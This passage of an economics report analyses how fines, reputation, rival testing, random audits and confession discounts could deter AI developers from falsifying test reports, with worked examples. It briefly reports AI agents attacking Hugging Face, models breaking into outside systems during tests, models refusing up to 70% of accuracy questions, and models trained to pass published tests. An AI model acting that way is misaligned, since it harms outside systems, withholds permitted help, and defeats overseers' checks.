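The best-known exposure of a misleading AI test result involved an exaggerated measure of ability. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, which its announcement called experimental, instead of the version people could download. Outsiders noticed within days, and LMArena said Meta should have made the difference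 clearer. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd.

Accounts from inside Meta differ. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, blamed differences between cloud services when outsiders couldn't reproduce the company's results. LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. That claim goes beyond the LMArena entry, which Meta had at least labelled as experimental.

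LeCun wasn't a neutral witness. Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, wrote that LeCun was planning to leave Meta and launch a start-up. By then he formally reported to the head of a new Meta lab and disagreed with the company's research strategy. Still, his remark about different models fits what outsiders had found on LMArena.

The most visible losses were inside the company. According to LeCun, as summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Many people left. Meta then paid roughly $14 to $15 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new lab.

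Counting that purchase as R would be a mistake, because Llama 4 had disappointed its users and Meta would have needed to catch up with its competitors even if it had never entered the ranking. As with a share price, the loss when people learn that a product is weak is separate from the loss when they learn that the company misled them. Meta's share price is little help here, because the company released the model on a weekend during a market crash over new American tariffs.

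Meta probably lost little business, because it gave Llama away and earned nearly all its revenue from advertisers, who had no reason to care about the ranking. No regulator appears to have fined it over the episode. The staff who lost their standing may have suffered more than the shareholders, which could deter other teams. Exposure was unusually easy, though, because anyone could download the model and try it.

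### Why a fine can't be multiplied by 7.5

Multiplying California's maximum fine by 7.5, which gives $7.5 million, does not produce a meaningful estimate of R. In Karpoff and colleagues' study of false accounts, 7.5 is the ratio of total reputational losses to total legal penalties across 384 companies, and most of those penalties were class-action settlements. The reputational losses were about 20 times as large as regulators' fines alone. Most of the companies paid no fine, so multiplying their fines by any number would wrongly imply that they lost no reputation.

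The ratio also doesn't mean that larger fines cause larger reputational losses. In the British cases, the size of the payment did not predict the reputational loss. If California raised its maximum fine to $10 million, the reputational loss from the same lie would not become ten times as large. A developer that cheated its customers could also lose far more business than one that hid a danger to strangers, even if both paid $1 million.

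Other ways of estimating R for the invented developer give very different answers. The table assumes the company is worth $965 billion, as in earlier examples. The last column shows how much more the developer would expect to lose in reputation by lying than by reporting honestly. The lie is deterred only if this difference exceeds $300 million.

| Basis for the estimate | R | Added expected cost of lying |
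|---|---|---|
| 7.5 times a $1 million fine | $7.5 million | $0.3 million |
| $2.71 for each dollar of a $300 million gain | $813 million | $33 million |
| 2.31% of company value, as when British companies harmed customers or investors | $22.3 billion | $892 million |
| No measurable loss, as when they harmed outsiders | About zero | About zero |

Only the third estimate would deter the developer. It's also a bold extrapolation, because the British companies were worth about £24 billion on average and larger companies tended to lose a smaller share of their value. But R would only have to reach 0.78% of company value, or $7.5 billion, which is far below 2.31%. At a 44% profit margin, the developer would have to lose about 11% of its revenue for three years to lose that much. Enough large customers might leave if they discovered that they had paid for abilities the model didn't have, but it's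 hard to imagine so many leaving over a hidden danger to other people.

### What share prices can reveal about AI developers

A fall in a listed developer's share price can measure R only if it follows the exposure of a false report. Even then, the legal costs and the price's correction for the false information must be subtracted first. If the shares fall after the developer truthfully reports an alarming test result, the fall measures the loss that lying would have avoided, which is part of the gain from lying, g, not R.

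The effect may also be too small to detect. Suppose a developer's shares typically move by 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Over three days, they would typically move by about 5.2%, nearly seven times the 0.78% loss that would deter the invented developer. Researchers would need about 170 exposures to distinguish an average loss of that size from chance. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a loss of trust in their AI models would be even harder to detect in their share prices.

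Sales records would be more useful. If a developer's false report was exposed, researchers could compare its contract renewal rate over the following year with its competitors' rates, though the scandal might also reduce trust in the competitors. They could also check whether the customers who left had relied on the false result or were merely shocked by it.

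## When repeated dealings among a few developers keep reports honest

Most customers of a frontier developer will want a newer model within months. A developer that loses their trust loses those later sales too, and the risk of losing them can keep it honest even if no court would punish it. Economists analyse such situations as repeated games, in which the same parties keep dealing with each other and can respond to what happened before. The risk of losing later sales deters misreporting only if the developer expects a long and profitable future, and some people at AI companies doubt that the current contest will last long.

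### Why honesty needs a profit margin

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied firms whose customers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that a cheated customer immediately warns everyone else. A firm that cheats therefore loses all its future customers for high-quality goods. Even so, firms in a perfectly competitive market would cheat, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of making high-quality goods, and a firm then loses no profit by giving up future sales of them. Firms stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that their future profit is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

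Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an early version of an article published in 1983, calculated how large the margin must be. If good work costs c, the worst work that a firm can sell costs c₀, and the interest rate per period is r, the price has to be at least

c + r(c − c₀)

Suppose a product costs $100 to make well and $80 to make badly, and the interest rate is 10%. At a price of $102, an honest firm earns $2 now and $2 in every later period, together worth $22 today. A firm that cheats earns $22 once and then has to leave the market. A margin of $2 is therefore just enough to keep the firm honest.

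The margin has to be much larger when customers rarely discover bad quality. Shapiro gives the example of safety features, which customers may be unable to judge even after purchase. If customers discover the true quality with probability p, r in the formula becomes r/p. At p = 5%, the $2 margin rises to $40. Becker's rule multiplies fines by the same factor of 20, but here customers pay the increase through higher prices.

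Klein and Leffler compare a firm's investment in its brand name to collateral. A luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop is nearly worthless if the shop loses its customers, so buying it gives the owner a reason to keep them. Assets that the owner could easily resell give no such reason. By that standard, a developer's computing capacity is poor collateral, because competitors would readily buy it while computing is scarce.

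### The condition for an AI developer

Let m be the profit per release that the developer earns only because customers trust its reports. If an exposed lie ends that trust permanently, the developer loses m at every later release. A dollar of profit at the next release is worth d today, so the whole loss is worth

dm + d²m + d³m + … = dm/(1 − d)

The developer suffers this loss with probability p, so it stays honest if

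g ≤ d·p·m/(1 − d)

Suppose m is $1 billion and p is 5%. At d = 0.9, the developer won't lie for less than $450 million, so the invented developer, which would gain $300 million, reports honestly. At d = 0.8, the limit falls to $200 million, so it lies. The two cases differ only in how much the developer values the future. The limit is the same whether it plans to lie once or at every release.

dm/(1 − d) is R, the loss of reputation, calculated from future profits instead of share prices. It is $9 billion at d = 0.9 and $4 billion at d = 0.8. Adding it to an R estimated from share prices would count some of the loss twice, since shares fall after an exposure partly because investors expect the developer to lose these profits. At d = 0.8, a $2 billion fine would raise the total sanction to the $6 billion needed.

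An m of $1 billion is a lot to assume. If the developer releases a model every 75 days, as OpenAI recently did with its flagships, it makes about $4.5 billion per release on revenue of $50 billion a year and a margin of 44%. To lose $1 billion per release, it would have to permanently lose customers responsible for 22% of its sales. Customers are much less likely to leave in such numbers if the developer hid a danger to strangers than if it exaggerated the model's abilities. If m were only $50 million, the limit would be $22.5 million even for the more patient developer.

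A d of 0.9 also implies more than ordinary impatience. With 75 days between releases, a 10% annual interest rate alone gives a d of about 0.98 and a limit of roughly $2.5 billion. For d to be as low as 0.9, the developer must also think there is an 8% chance at each release that its trust-dependent profit will end for an unrelated reason, such as a competitor taking its customers.

Growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting demand to grow needs a smaller margin to stay honest, because it has more future profit to lose. If m grew by 10% with each release, the limit for the developer with d = 0.8 would rise from $200 million to $367 million, enough to make it honest again. A developer that has stopped growing therefore has more reason to lie than a growing one with the same current profit.

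The threat weakens when a lie takes longer to expose. If customers learned of the lie after five releases instead of one, the limit at d = 0.9 would fall from $450 million to $295 million, and the developer would lie. Five releases take about a year, but exposure can take much longer. Volkswagen sold its rigged diesels in America for about seven years.

### False alarms

Customers may also stop trusting a developer that told the truth. If this happens with probability q at each release, the value V of an honest developer's trust-dependent profit is this release's m plus whatever it expects to keep:

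V = m + d(1 − q)V, so V = m/(1 − d + dq)

A lie raises the chance of losing that future from q to p, which costs d(p − q)V. The developer now stays honest if

g ≤ d(p − q)m/(1 − d + dq)

At d = 0.9, a q of 1% reduces the limit from $450 million to $330 million, and a q of 2% reduces it to $229 million. The invented developer is honest when q is 1% but not when it is 2%. False alarms weaken deterrence by narrowing the gap between p and q, as they do for fines, and also by reducing V, because even an honest developer expects to lose its reputation eventually. With a 1% chance per release, it has almost a 40% chance of losing its reputation within 50 releases, or about ten years.

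Permanent distrust is thus a harsh response to weak evidence. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied temporary punishment in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Members can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. In the model, whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, all the firms produce at normal competitive levels for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

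In the model, the threat of a price war deters every firm from cheating, so price wars follow only chance falls in demand. The firms know this but still start a price war when prices are low, because if they ignored low prices whenever they believed nobody had cheated, each could overproduce without consequence and the cartel would collapse.

The same idea can be applied to customers who stay away from a suspected developer for T releases and then return. The limit becomes

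g ≤ d(p − q)(1 − dᵀ)m/[1 − d + dq(1 − dᵀ)]

The table uses d = 0.9, p = 5%, q = 1% and m = $1 billion. The last column is the present value of what false alarms cost a developer that never lies.

| How long customers stay away | Largest gain deterred | Cost to an honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 releases | $142 million | $355 million |
| 10 releases | $221 million | $554 million |
| 22 releases | $300 million | $750 million |
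| For good | $330 million | $826 million |

Customers would have to stay away for 22 releases, or about four and a half years, to deter the hypothetical developer, and they probably wouldn't. A cartel member joins a price war because the others are already flooding the market and it would lose money by holding back. But a customer who thinks the developer is probably innocent, or who wants the best model, gains nothing by boycotting it for years.

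### Why a good name can wear out

In practice, customers trust a developer to varying degrees, not fully or not at all as assumed so far, and a very good reputation can protect a developer that lies. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) models a long-lived firm that is either incorruptible or willing to do whatever is most profitable. Its customers see only imperfect signs of how it behaves.

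With the p and q of the worked example, a false report is five times as likely as an honest one to lead to a scandal. One scandal then lowers customers' confidence that a developer is incorruptible from 99% to 95%, or from 50% to 17%. The most trusted developer therefore loses the least from a single lie, and so is tempted to lie.

But repeated false reports would erode customers' confidence. If that developer published 100 of them and five caused scandals, the average we would expect, confidence would fall from 99% to about 61%. After 200 false reports and ten scandals, it would be below 3%. Cripps and colleagues prove that when customers see only imperfect signs of a firm's behaviour, they will almost certainly learn in the end what kind of firm it is, unless the behaviour it is known for would be in its interest even without a reputation to protect. After that, belief in the firm's good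 character can't keep it honest, though the threat of losing customers still might.

The proof requires every sign to be ambiguous. If a lie left conclusive evidence, such as an email ordering staff to delete results, one exposure could destroy even an excellent reputation, so a firm could have reason to protect its reputation indefinitely. Reputations can also last if customers have continual reason to wonder whether the firm has changed. A new chief executive or a takeover at an AI developer might have this effect, because customers unsure about the new management will pay more attention to the next scandal.

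### Rivals as monitors

Competitors are better placed than most outsiders to notice a false report. They run similar tests, employ people who used to work for each other, and know which results are implausible. They may also profit if the false report is exposed. If the invented developer lost $1 billion of profit per release and three rivals split it equally, each would gain about $333 million per release.

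In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. Both companies were willing to publish unflattering findings about a competitor, although each had agreed to the exercise.

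In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would search the other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers. The agreement covered only models already on sale, and both companies promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports second-hand that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

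Even if they had signed the agreement, it would have done little to expose a false score. The tester would have seen the model on sale, with its safeguards, rather than the version the developer had tested before release. The ban on keeping data might also have made it hard to prove a discrepancy later. The tests could still have revealed dangerous behaviour that a system card left out.

Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, has proposed that rivals test each other's models before release. In July, he called for peer review by rival labs and suggested, as the most immediate step, that the leading companies talk about safety every few weeks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September, he described a system in which competitors would grade one another and raise the alarm if they found a problem (Abdullahi, *Elon Musk’s AI Safety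 Plan*, 2026). He argued that it could start at once, without a new regulator, and compared it to the American film industry's rating system, which studios set up to avoid government censorship.

Developers have reasons to refuse to let rivals test their models. A rival could learn a model's weaknesses, or use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. According to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, Musk proposes auditing the test logs, since large-scale copying should leave a trace. Liability may be harder to deal with. Ehsan reports Musk's view that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had documented a danger. That would make ignoring a warning costly, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep rivals from testing its models. The first developer to volunteer would run a legal risk that its competitors avoided, so Ehsan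 argues that such testing probably can't remain voluntary.

### Exaggeration and silence

A rival also has an interest in making a problem sound worse than it is. While arguing for cross-testing, Musk said that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face for a week. California, which is suing OpenAI over the attack, says in its complaint that it lasted about two and a half days. Musk may have been speaking loosely, but a customer who relied on a competitor's account would have been misled.

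If customers expect rivals to exaggerate, they will discount true accusations as well. Suppose one report in ten is false, and a rival would accuse a dishonest developer 60% of the time and an honest one 40% of the time. Its accusation then raises the probability that a report is false only from 10% to 14%. An accusation is much more useful if others can repeat the test behind it. Musk's suggestion that companies publish their safety-testing tools would make such tests easier to repeat, although a developer could then train its models to pass them.

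The larger danger may be that developers stay silent about each other's lies. Each has weaknesses that the others could expose, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Suppose a rival could gain $600 million by exposing a lie, but the accused developer would retaliate by looking for the rival's faults, which would cost the rival $100 million at every later release. At d = 0.9, those losses are equivalent to losing $900 million today, so the rival stays silent. At d = 0.8, they are equivalent to only $400 million, so the rival speaks up. Patience therefore makes a developer more honest, but it also makes it easier for dishonest developers to maintain a truce.

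The leading companies are also starting to cooperate. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its two main competitors. The talks had been going on for weeks, and OpenAI's head of global policy said that the companies didn't need an exemption from competition law and that firms in other industries, such as aviation, had long helped each other with safety (凤凰网, *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施*, 2026). Such talks could reveal a danger much faster than a public dispute would. They could also lead companies to settle doubts about each other's reports in private, and it has not been reported whether outsiders would hear of a problem.

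Customers also have less choice when there are few developers. In Klein and Leffler's argument, a developer is deterred only by the profit that customers would take away, so high profits in a concentrated market do not necessarily give it more to lose. A company that had built its products around one developer's models might keep paying for years even if it believed nothing in the system cards. If half of those who stopped trusting the invented developer had no acceptable alternative and stayed, m would be $500 million and the limit at d = 0.9 would fall to $225 million.

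### When one company's scandal hurts the others

Customers who can't check individual reports may judge a developer partly by what others in the industry have done. Tirole (1993) modelled this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, published in final form in 1996. In the model, some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when it benefits them. Employers have a limited chance of discovering that a person has cheated before, so they also consider how the whole group has behaved.

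One bad period can then do lasting damage. If a temporary temptation leads many people to cheat, their spoiled records give them less reason to be honest afterwards. Newcomers with clean records face the same suspicion, and since honesty won't earn them trust for a long time, they cheat as well. The suspicion therefore remains justified after the original offenders have gone. A short crackdown doesn't undo the damage, because restoring trust takes a minimum number of honest periods. Tirole presents this as an example, not a general law, and the model has many more participants than there are frontier developers. But if the same mechanism applies to them, a few years of misleading system cards could leave a new, honest developer unable to convince anyone.

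Tirole applies the same reasoning inside a company. People who buy a car don't know who built it, so they can't punish a careless worker. They can only avoid the brand. Workers take care because the company might dismiss them if they don't. If managers can't see who did careless work either, the company can't maintain a reputation for quality. Similarly, an AI developer's customers can't punish an engineer who discarded an inconvenient test run, so the developer has to be able to find out who did it.

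*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) measures how Volkswagen's fraud affected the other German carmakers in the United States. It compares changes in their sales with changes at carmakers from other countries, and estimates how much buyers would pay for each car. After the scandal, buyers valued the other German companies' cars at $2,057 less on average, and those companies' annual sales fell by 34.6%.

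That percentage may overstate the damage. If some buyers switched from German to Japanese cars, Japanese sales rose, which widened the gap between the two groups. Some of the fall may also reflect reasonable suspicion of the other German companies rather than guilt by association. Daimler, which makes Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims over its own diesel emissions.

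A spillover of this size would change a rival's decision to expose a lie. The rival that stood to gain $333 million per release would lose $346 million if the scandal also cost it 34.6% of its own $1 billion in trust-dependent profit, so it would be slightly better off keeping quiet. It would also have a reason to prevent its competitors from lying, by supporting common testing standards or warning them privately.

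The effect on the liar depends on whether customers can tell the companies apart. If the liar still loses the full $1 billion per release, the others' losses don't affect its decision. But if customers lose faith in AI test reports generally, and the $1 billion loss is split equally among five developers, the liar bears only $200 million. Its limit at d = 0.9 then falls from $450 million to $90 million. With 50 developers, the limit would be $9 million, so having few developers helps, though not enough to deter the lie in the example.

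### When the race seems nearly over

A firm has no reason to be honest in a sale it knows is its last. Klein and Leffler show that if customers also know when that sale will be, the firm has no reason to be honest in earlier sales either. Customers expect bad quality in the last period and pay accordingly, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If nobody knows when the last sale will be, honesty can survive, but it becomes less attractive as the end seems closer.

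A developer might expect these repeated dealings to end if it thinks one company will gain a decisive lead. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI systems can help build better AI systems. Amodei was writing about countries, but a developer could apply the same reasoning to its competitors. A reputation might then be worth little, because the winner might no longer need customers' trust and the losers might have no customers left.

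The table multiplies a d of 0.98, which reflects interest alone, by the chance that the race continues after each release. As before, p is 5%, m is $1 billion, and there are no false alarms.

| Chance per release that the race ends | Resulting d | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | $2.45 billion |
| 5% | 0.93 | $675 million |
| 10% | 0.88 | $374 million |
| 15% | 0.83 | $249 million |
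| 20% | 0.78 | $181 million |

The invented developer becomes dishonest once it puts the chance of the race ending above 12.5% per release, which means it expects the race to last fewer than eight more releases on average, or about 20 months. If false alarms make q 1%, that threshold is about 27 months.

Fear of a catastrophe has a much smaller effect. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). A 10% chance over ten years is about 0.2% per 75-day release, which would lower the limit from $2.45 billion to about $2.2 billion, still far above the gain in the example.

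Developers' beliefs about a decisive lead are therefore more important, and harder to observe. Their public behaviour provides mixed evidence. Anthropic sold shares to investors who hope for profits over many years, which suggests that it expects its customers to remain important. But in September Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk expressed support, so the heads of three competing companies apparently think the pace is too fast.

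A race can also increase g. If being six weeks late could end a developer's chance of winning, avoiding the delay is worth far more than the $300 million in lost sales. A slowdown would reduce both temptations to misreport if it made a decisive lead less likely at each release. If it only spaced the same releases further apart, d would fall slightly, because the developer would wait longer for each future profit.

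## How to raise the chance of detection

A developer's expected penalty is the chance of sanction, p, times the size of the penalty, so raising p makes every penalty deter more, whether it is a fine, lost customers or lost future sales. Authorities can raise p by inspecting developers, changing who pays the inspectors, rewarding confessions or encouraging employees to speak up. These methods all cost money and can fail, and some also raise q, the chance that an honest developer suffers the same penalty.

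### Inspections that developers can't predict

If developers know when someone will check, they may behave well only then. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied American air-quality sites that measured particle pollution every sixth day, on dates the federal government published in advance. Using 13 years of satellite data, Zou found 1.6% less particle pollution around these sites on monitored days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had been clean. Sites that took measurements every day had no gap.

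The satellite passed only once a day and measured the whole column of air, not just the air at ground level. But errors from these limitations wouldn't follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most likely explanation. Local governments may have contributed, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

A developer that knew which reports an inspector would open could take care over those and neglect the rest. Choosing reports at random, without notice, prevents this. Checking every report may cost less than it seems. A monitoring site that took daily measurements cost about $41,000 a year, against $21,000 for one that took them every sixth day, so six times the coverage cost only about twice as much. Much of the cost of inspecting a developer would probably also be fixed, because inspectors first have to learn how its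 systems work.

Those who control monitoring instruments can switch them off to avoid recording bad results. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that seemed to have been shut down strategically. Similarly, an AI developer can choose not to log an alarming test.

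Inspections should also be thorough. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the field, describes companies that make themselves hard to inspect, for example by adding clean dummy areas to a factory. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections encourage such tricks, while more thorough ones discourage them, because hiding works less well against a careful inspector. A regulator that can afford either ten quick visits or two in which its staff re-run the tests may do better with the two.

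Suppose an authority picks one report in five at random and reads the full logs. It finds a discrepancy in 90% of false reports and 10% of honest ones, compared with 60% and 30% in the earlier chain of probabilities. If nothing else changes, p rises from 5% to 7.8% and q stays at about 1%. The smallest sanction that would deter the invented developer falls from $7.5 billion to $4.4 billion, and an honest developer's expected loss falls from $75 million to $42 million.

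### Where to spend a limited number of audits

Some false reports are worth more than others, so an authority shouldn't spread its audits evenly. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model people who can claim different benefits by lying about themselves. If a false claim brings a benefit b, an audit always exposes it, and exposure costs the liar F, then auditing that kind of claim with probability a leaves the liar with b − aF on average. To hold every lie to the same payoff u, the authority needs

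a = (b − u)/F

The most rewarding claims therefore get the most audits, and claims that bring no benefit get none.

Suppose a developer earns $300 million more by rating a model low-risk than by rating it high-risk, and $150 million more by rating it medium-risk than high-risk, while being exposed for lying costs it $3 billion. To remove any expected gain from lying (u = 0), the authority must audit 10% of low ratings and 5% of medium ones. If 100 honest reports include 50 low ratings, 40 medium and 10 high, that takes seven audits. If the authority instead spread those seven audits evenly over all 100 reports, a developer that falsely rated a high-risk model low-risk would gain $90 million on average.

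Lying can spread when there are too few audits, because each additional false claim makes an audit of the others less likely. If all 100 developers claim low risk and the authority can afford only four audits, each faces an expected penalty of $120 million. A developer with a medium-risk model gains $150 million by lying, so it lies too. Das and colleagues prove that no audit plan can rule out this outcome below a certain budget, which is five audits in this example. Below that budget, the authority does best by spending everything on auditing the most rewarding claim. Doubling the penalty would halve the number of audits it needs.

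The model assumes that audits never accuse an honest person, and that there are so many people that no one person affects the overall pattern. Neither assumption holds for frontier developers. Still, it seems sound to follow the basic advice and look hardest at the reports that claim a powerful new model is safe.

Statistical flags can also help an authority choose which reports to audit. One test described earlier flagged 20% of false reports and 5% of honest ones. An authority that audited only flagged reports would be four times as likely to audit a given false report as a given honest one. This would raise the likelihood ratio L from 5 to 20 if the later evidence were independent of the flag. But developers could misstate their scores by less than the test's tolerance, so the authority would also have to audit some unflagged reports at random.

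### Watching past offenders more closely

American companies have often obeyed environmental rules even though violations rarely led to a fine. Heyes cites figures from Connecticut, where the authorities found about 800 violations in an average year but fined only 21 of them, an average of $221 each. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which a regulator keeps most companies in a lightly inspected group and moves any that it catches to a second group, with more inspections and larger fines. A company in the second group can return to the first if it passes an inspection, so it obeys partly to avoid the fine and partly to get back to easier treatment.

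For test reports, suppose that a lie in the first group carries no fine, but has a probability p₁ of landing the developer in the second group. There, an inspector checks each report with probability p₂, fines the developer F if the report is false, and returns it to the first group if the report is honest. A developer that always lies in the second group loses p₂F on average per report. One that is honest there gives up g, but can lie again after it returns. With a discount factor d, honesty in the second group is the better choice if

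p₂F ≥ g(1 − d + dp₁)/(1 − d + dp₁ + dp₂)

With g = $300 million, p₁ = 5%, p₂ = 20% and d = 0.9, a fine of about $670 million is enough. Without the chance of return, it would have to be $1.5 billion. Economists call this effect leverage.

The drawback of leverage is that the developer lies whenever it is in the first group. It files an average of 20 reports there for every five in the second group, so only a fifth of its reports are honest. That may be tolerable for minor pollution, but it's a bad tradeoff for reports on catastrophic risk.

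*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the scheme in a laboratory with 114 students and found a weaker effect. In one version, obeying cost 200 units, and the average fine for disobeying in the strict group was 150. The theory predicts that nobody in the lenient group will obey and everyone in the strict group will. The actual rates were 11% and 63%. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that the scheme may also work less well when companies differ and the regulator doesn't know what obeying costs each of them.

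Regulators can also impose closer scrutiny on repeat offenders on top of ordinary penalties. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated a model of American air-pollution enforcement in which plants with serious violations face tougher treatment. In their simulations, without that escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, or fines would have to be 519% higher to keep damage constant. An AI authority could similarly place inspectors inside a developer for several releases after catching it in a lie.

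Companies need a way out, though. Cason and Gangadharan describe a version with a third group that companies can never leave. It sharply reduces violations as long as inspectors make no mistakes, but if inspectors sometimes accuse honest companies, every company eventually ends up in the third group.

### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Since 1996, many of the more polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that the factory hires and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with these audits. Before the experiment, a factory could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them. In principle, an auditor caught cheating could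 lose its licence.

The researchers worked with the state regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the real cost of the work. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

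Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often placing it just below the limit. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to do so. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from which auditors were chosen. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

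This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the factories at random and measured pollution independently. But they introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Unlike paying for each violation found, paying for accuracy gives the auditor no reason to accuse an honest factory, so it should raise p without raising q.

An AI authority could use the same scheme only if the developer kept a copy of the model version it tested, along with the logs. The Gujarat engineers could return to the same chimney within a few weeks, but a developer may have retrained its model by then.

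Even an auditor whom the government chooses and pays can lose its independence. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) studied a 2016 reform in China. Local officials had been tampering with air-quality stations, for example by spraying water near the sensors, so the central government handed the stations to six companies that it selected and paid. City governments then became more likely to give other contracts to the company that ran their stations. The probability rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

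After those contracts, the stations reported cleaner air, but satellites showed no change. The economists estimate that the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in these cities. Officials still young enough to be promoted accounted for the effect, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

An evaluator of AI models might similarly hope to get consulting work, free computing power or a job from a developer. The pool of experts is small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report on SB 53, by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, one is now at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California agency that receives developers' risk summaries. This overlap shows why evaluators may need limits on what they can accept from a developer, including for some time after an evaluation, though it doesn't suggest that the report was biased.

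### Discounts for developers that confess

An authority can also reduce the penalty for developers that admit to a false report. If a developer that has lied stays silent, it expects to lose pS. If the authority offers a smaller but certain penalty, r, the developer does better to confess whenever

r < pS

Before lying, the developer knows it will end up paying r, so the lie is worthwhile only if g > r. If r is just below pS, this is almost the same as the original condition, g > pS, so deterrence barely changes. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of an offender with a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, who will confess if the fine for confessing is $99.

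*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves the cost of finding offenders who confess, and those offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. In the worked example, with S at $7.5 billion, a liar expects to lose $375 million, so it should confess if the penalty for doing so is $374 million. An honest developer expects to lose only $75 million through false accusations, so it has no reason to confess to something it didn't do.

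However, the offer must expire before the developer learns of an investigation. If it stayed open until an investigator found a discrepancy, the developer could lie, wait, and confess only if one was found. In the earlier chain, investigators find a discrepancy in 24% of false reports, so the developer's expected penalty would be 24% of $374 million, or about $90 million.

A single discount also prompts developers to confess some lies but not others. Suppose, as before, that false reports have an 8% chance of sanction on widely seen tests and a 2% chance on secretive ones. A developer that lied about a secretive test expects to lose $150 million, so it won't pay $374 million to confess. One that lied about a widely seen test expects to lose $600 million, so it will. The discount therefore leaves the best-hidden lies unconfessed and makes those that are easier to detect cheaper.

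Even if a legislature reduces the fine for confessing, it can't stop customers from leaving when they hear the confession. If the developer lost even $750 million in business by confessing, it would stay silent with no fine at all. Keeping confessions confidential would solve this, but the public would go on relying on the false report unless the developer also had to publish a correction.

Confessing may also require the developer to fix the problem. Heyes describes research by John Livernois and C. J. McKenna on factories whose pollution filters stop working. A factory that reports the breakdown has to repair the filter, so if the penalty for the breakdown is too high, more factories stay silent and leave it broken. A developer that confessed to hiding a dangerous capability might have to add a safeguard costing $280 million a year, and it would consider that cost along with the penalty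 when deciding whether to confess.

Under SB 53, the expected fine is so small that there is hardly anything to discount.

### Awards and protection for employees

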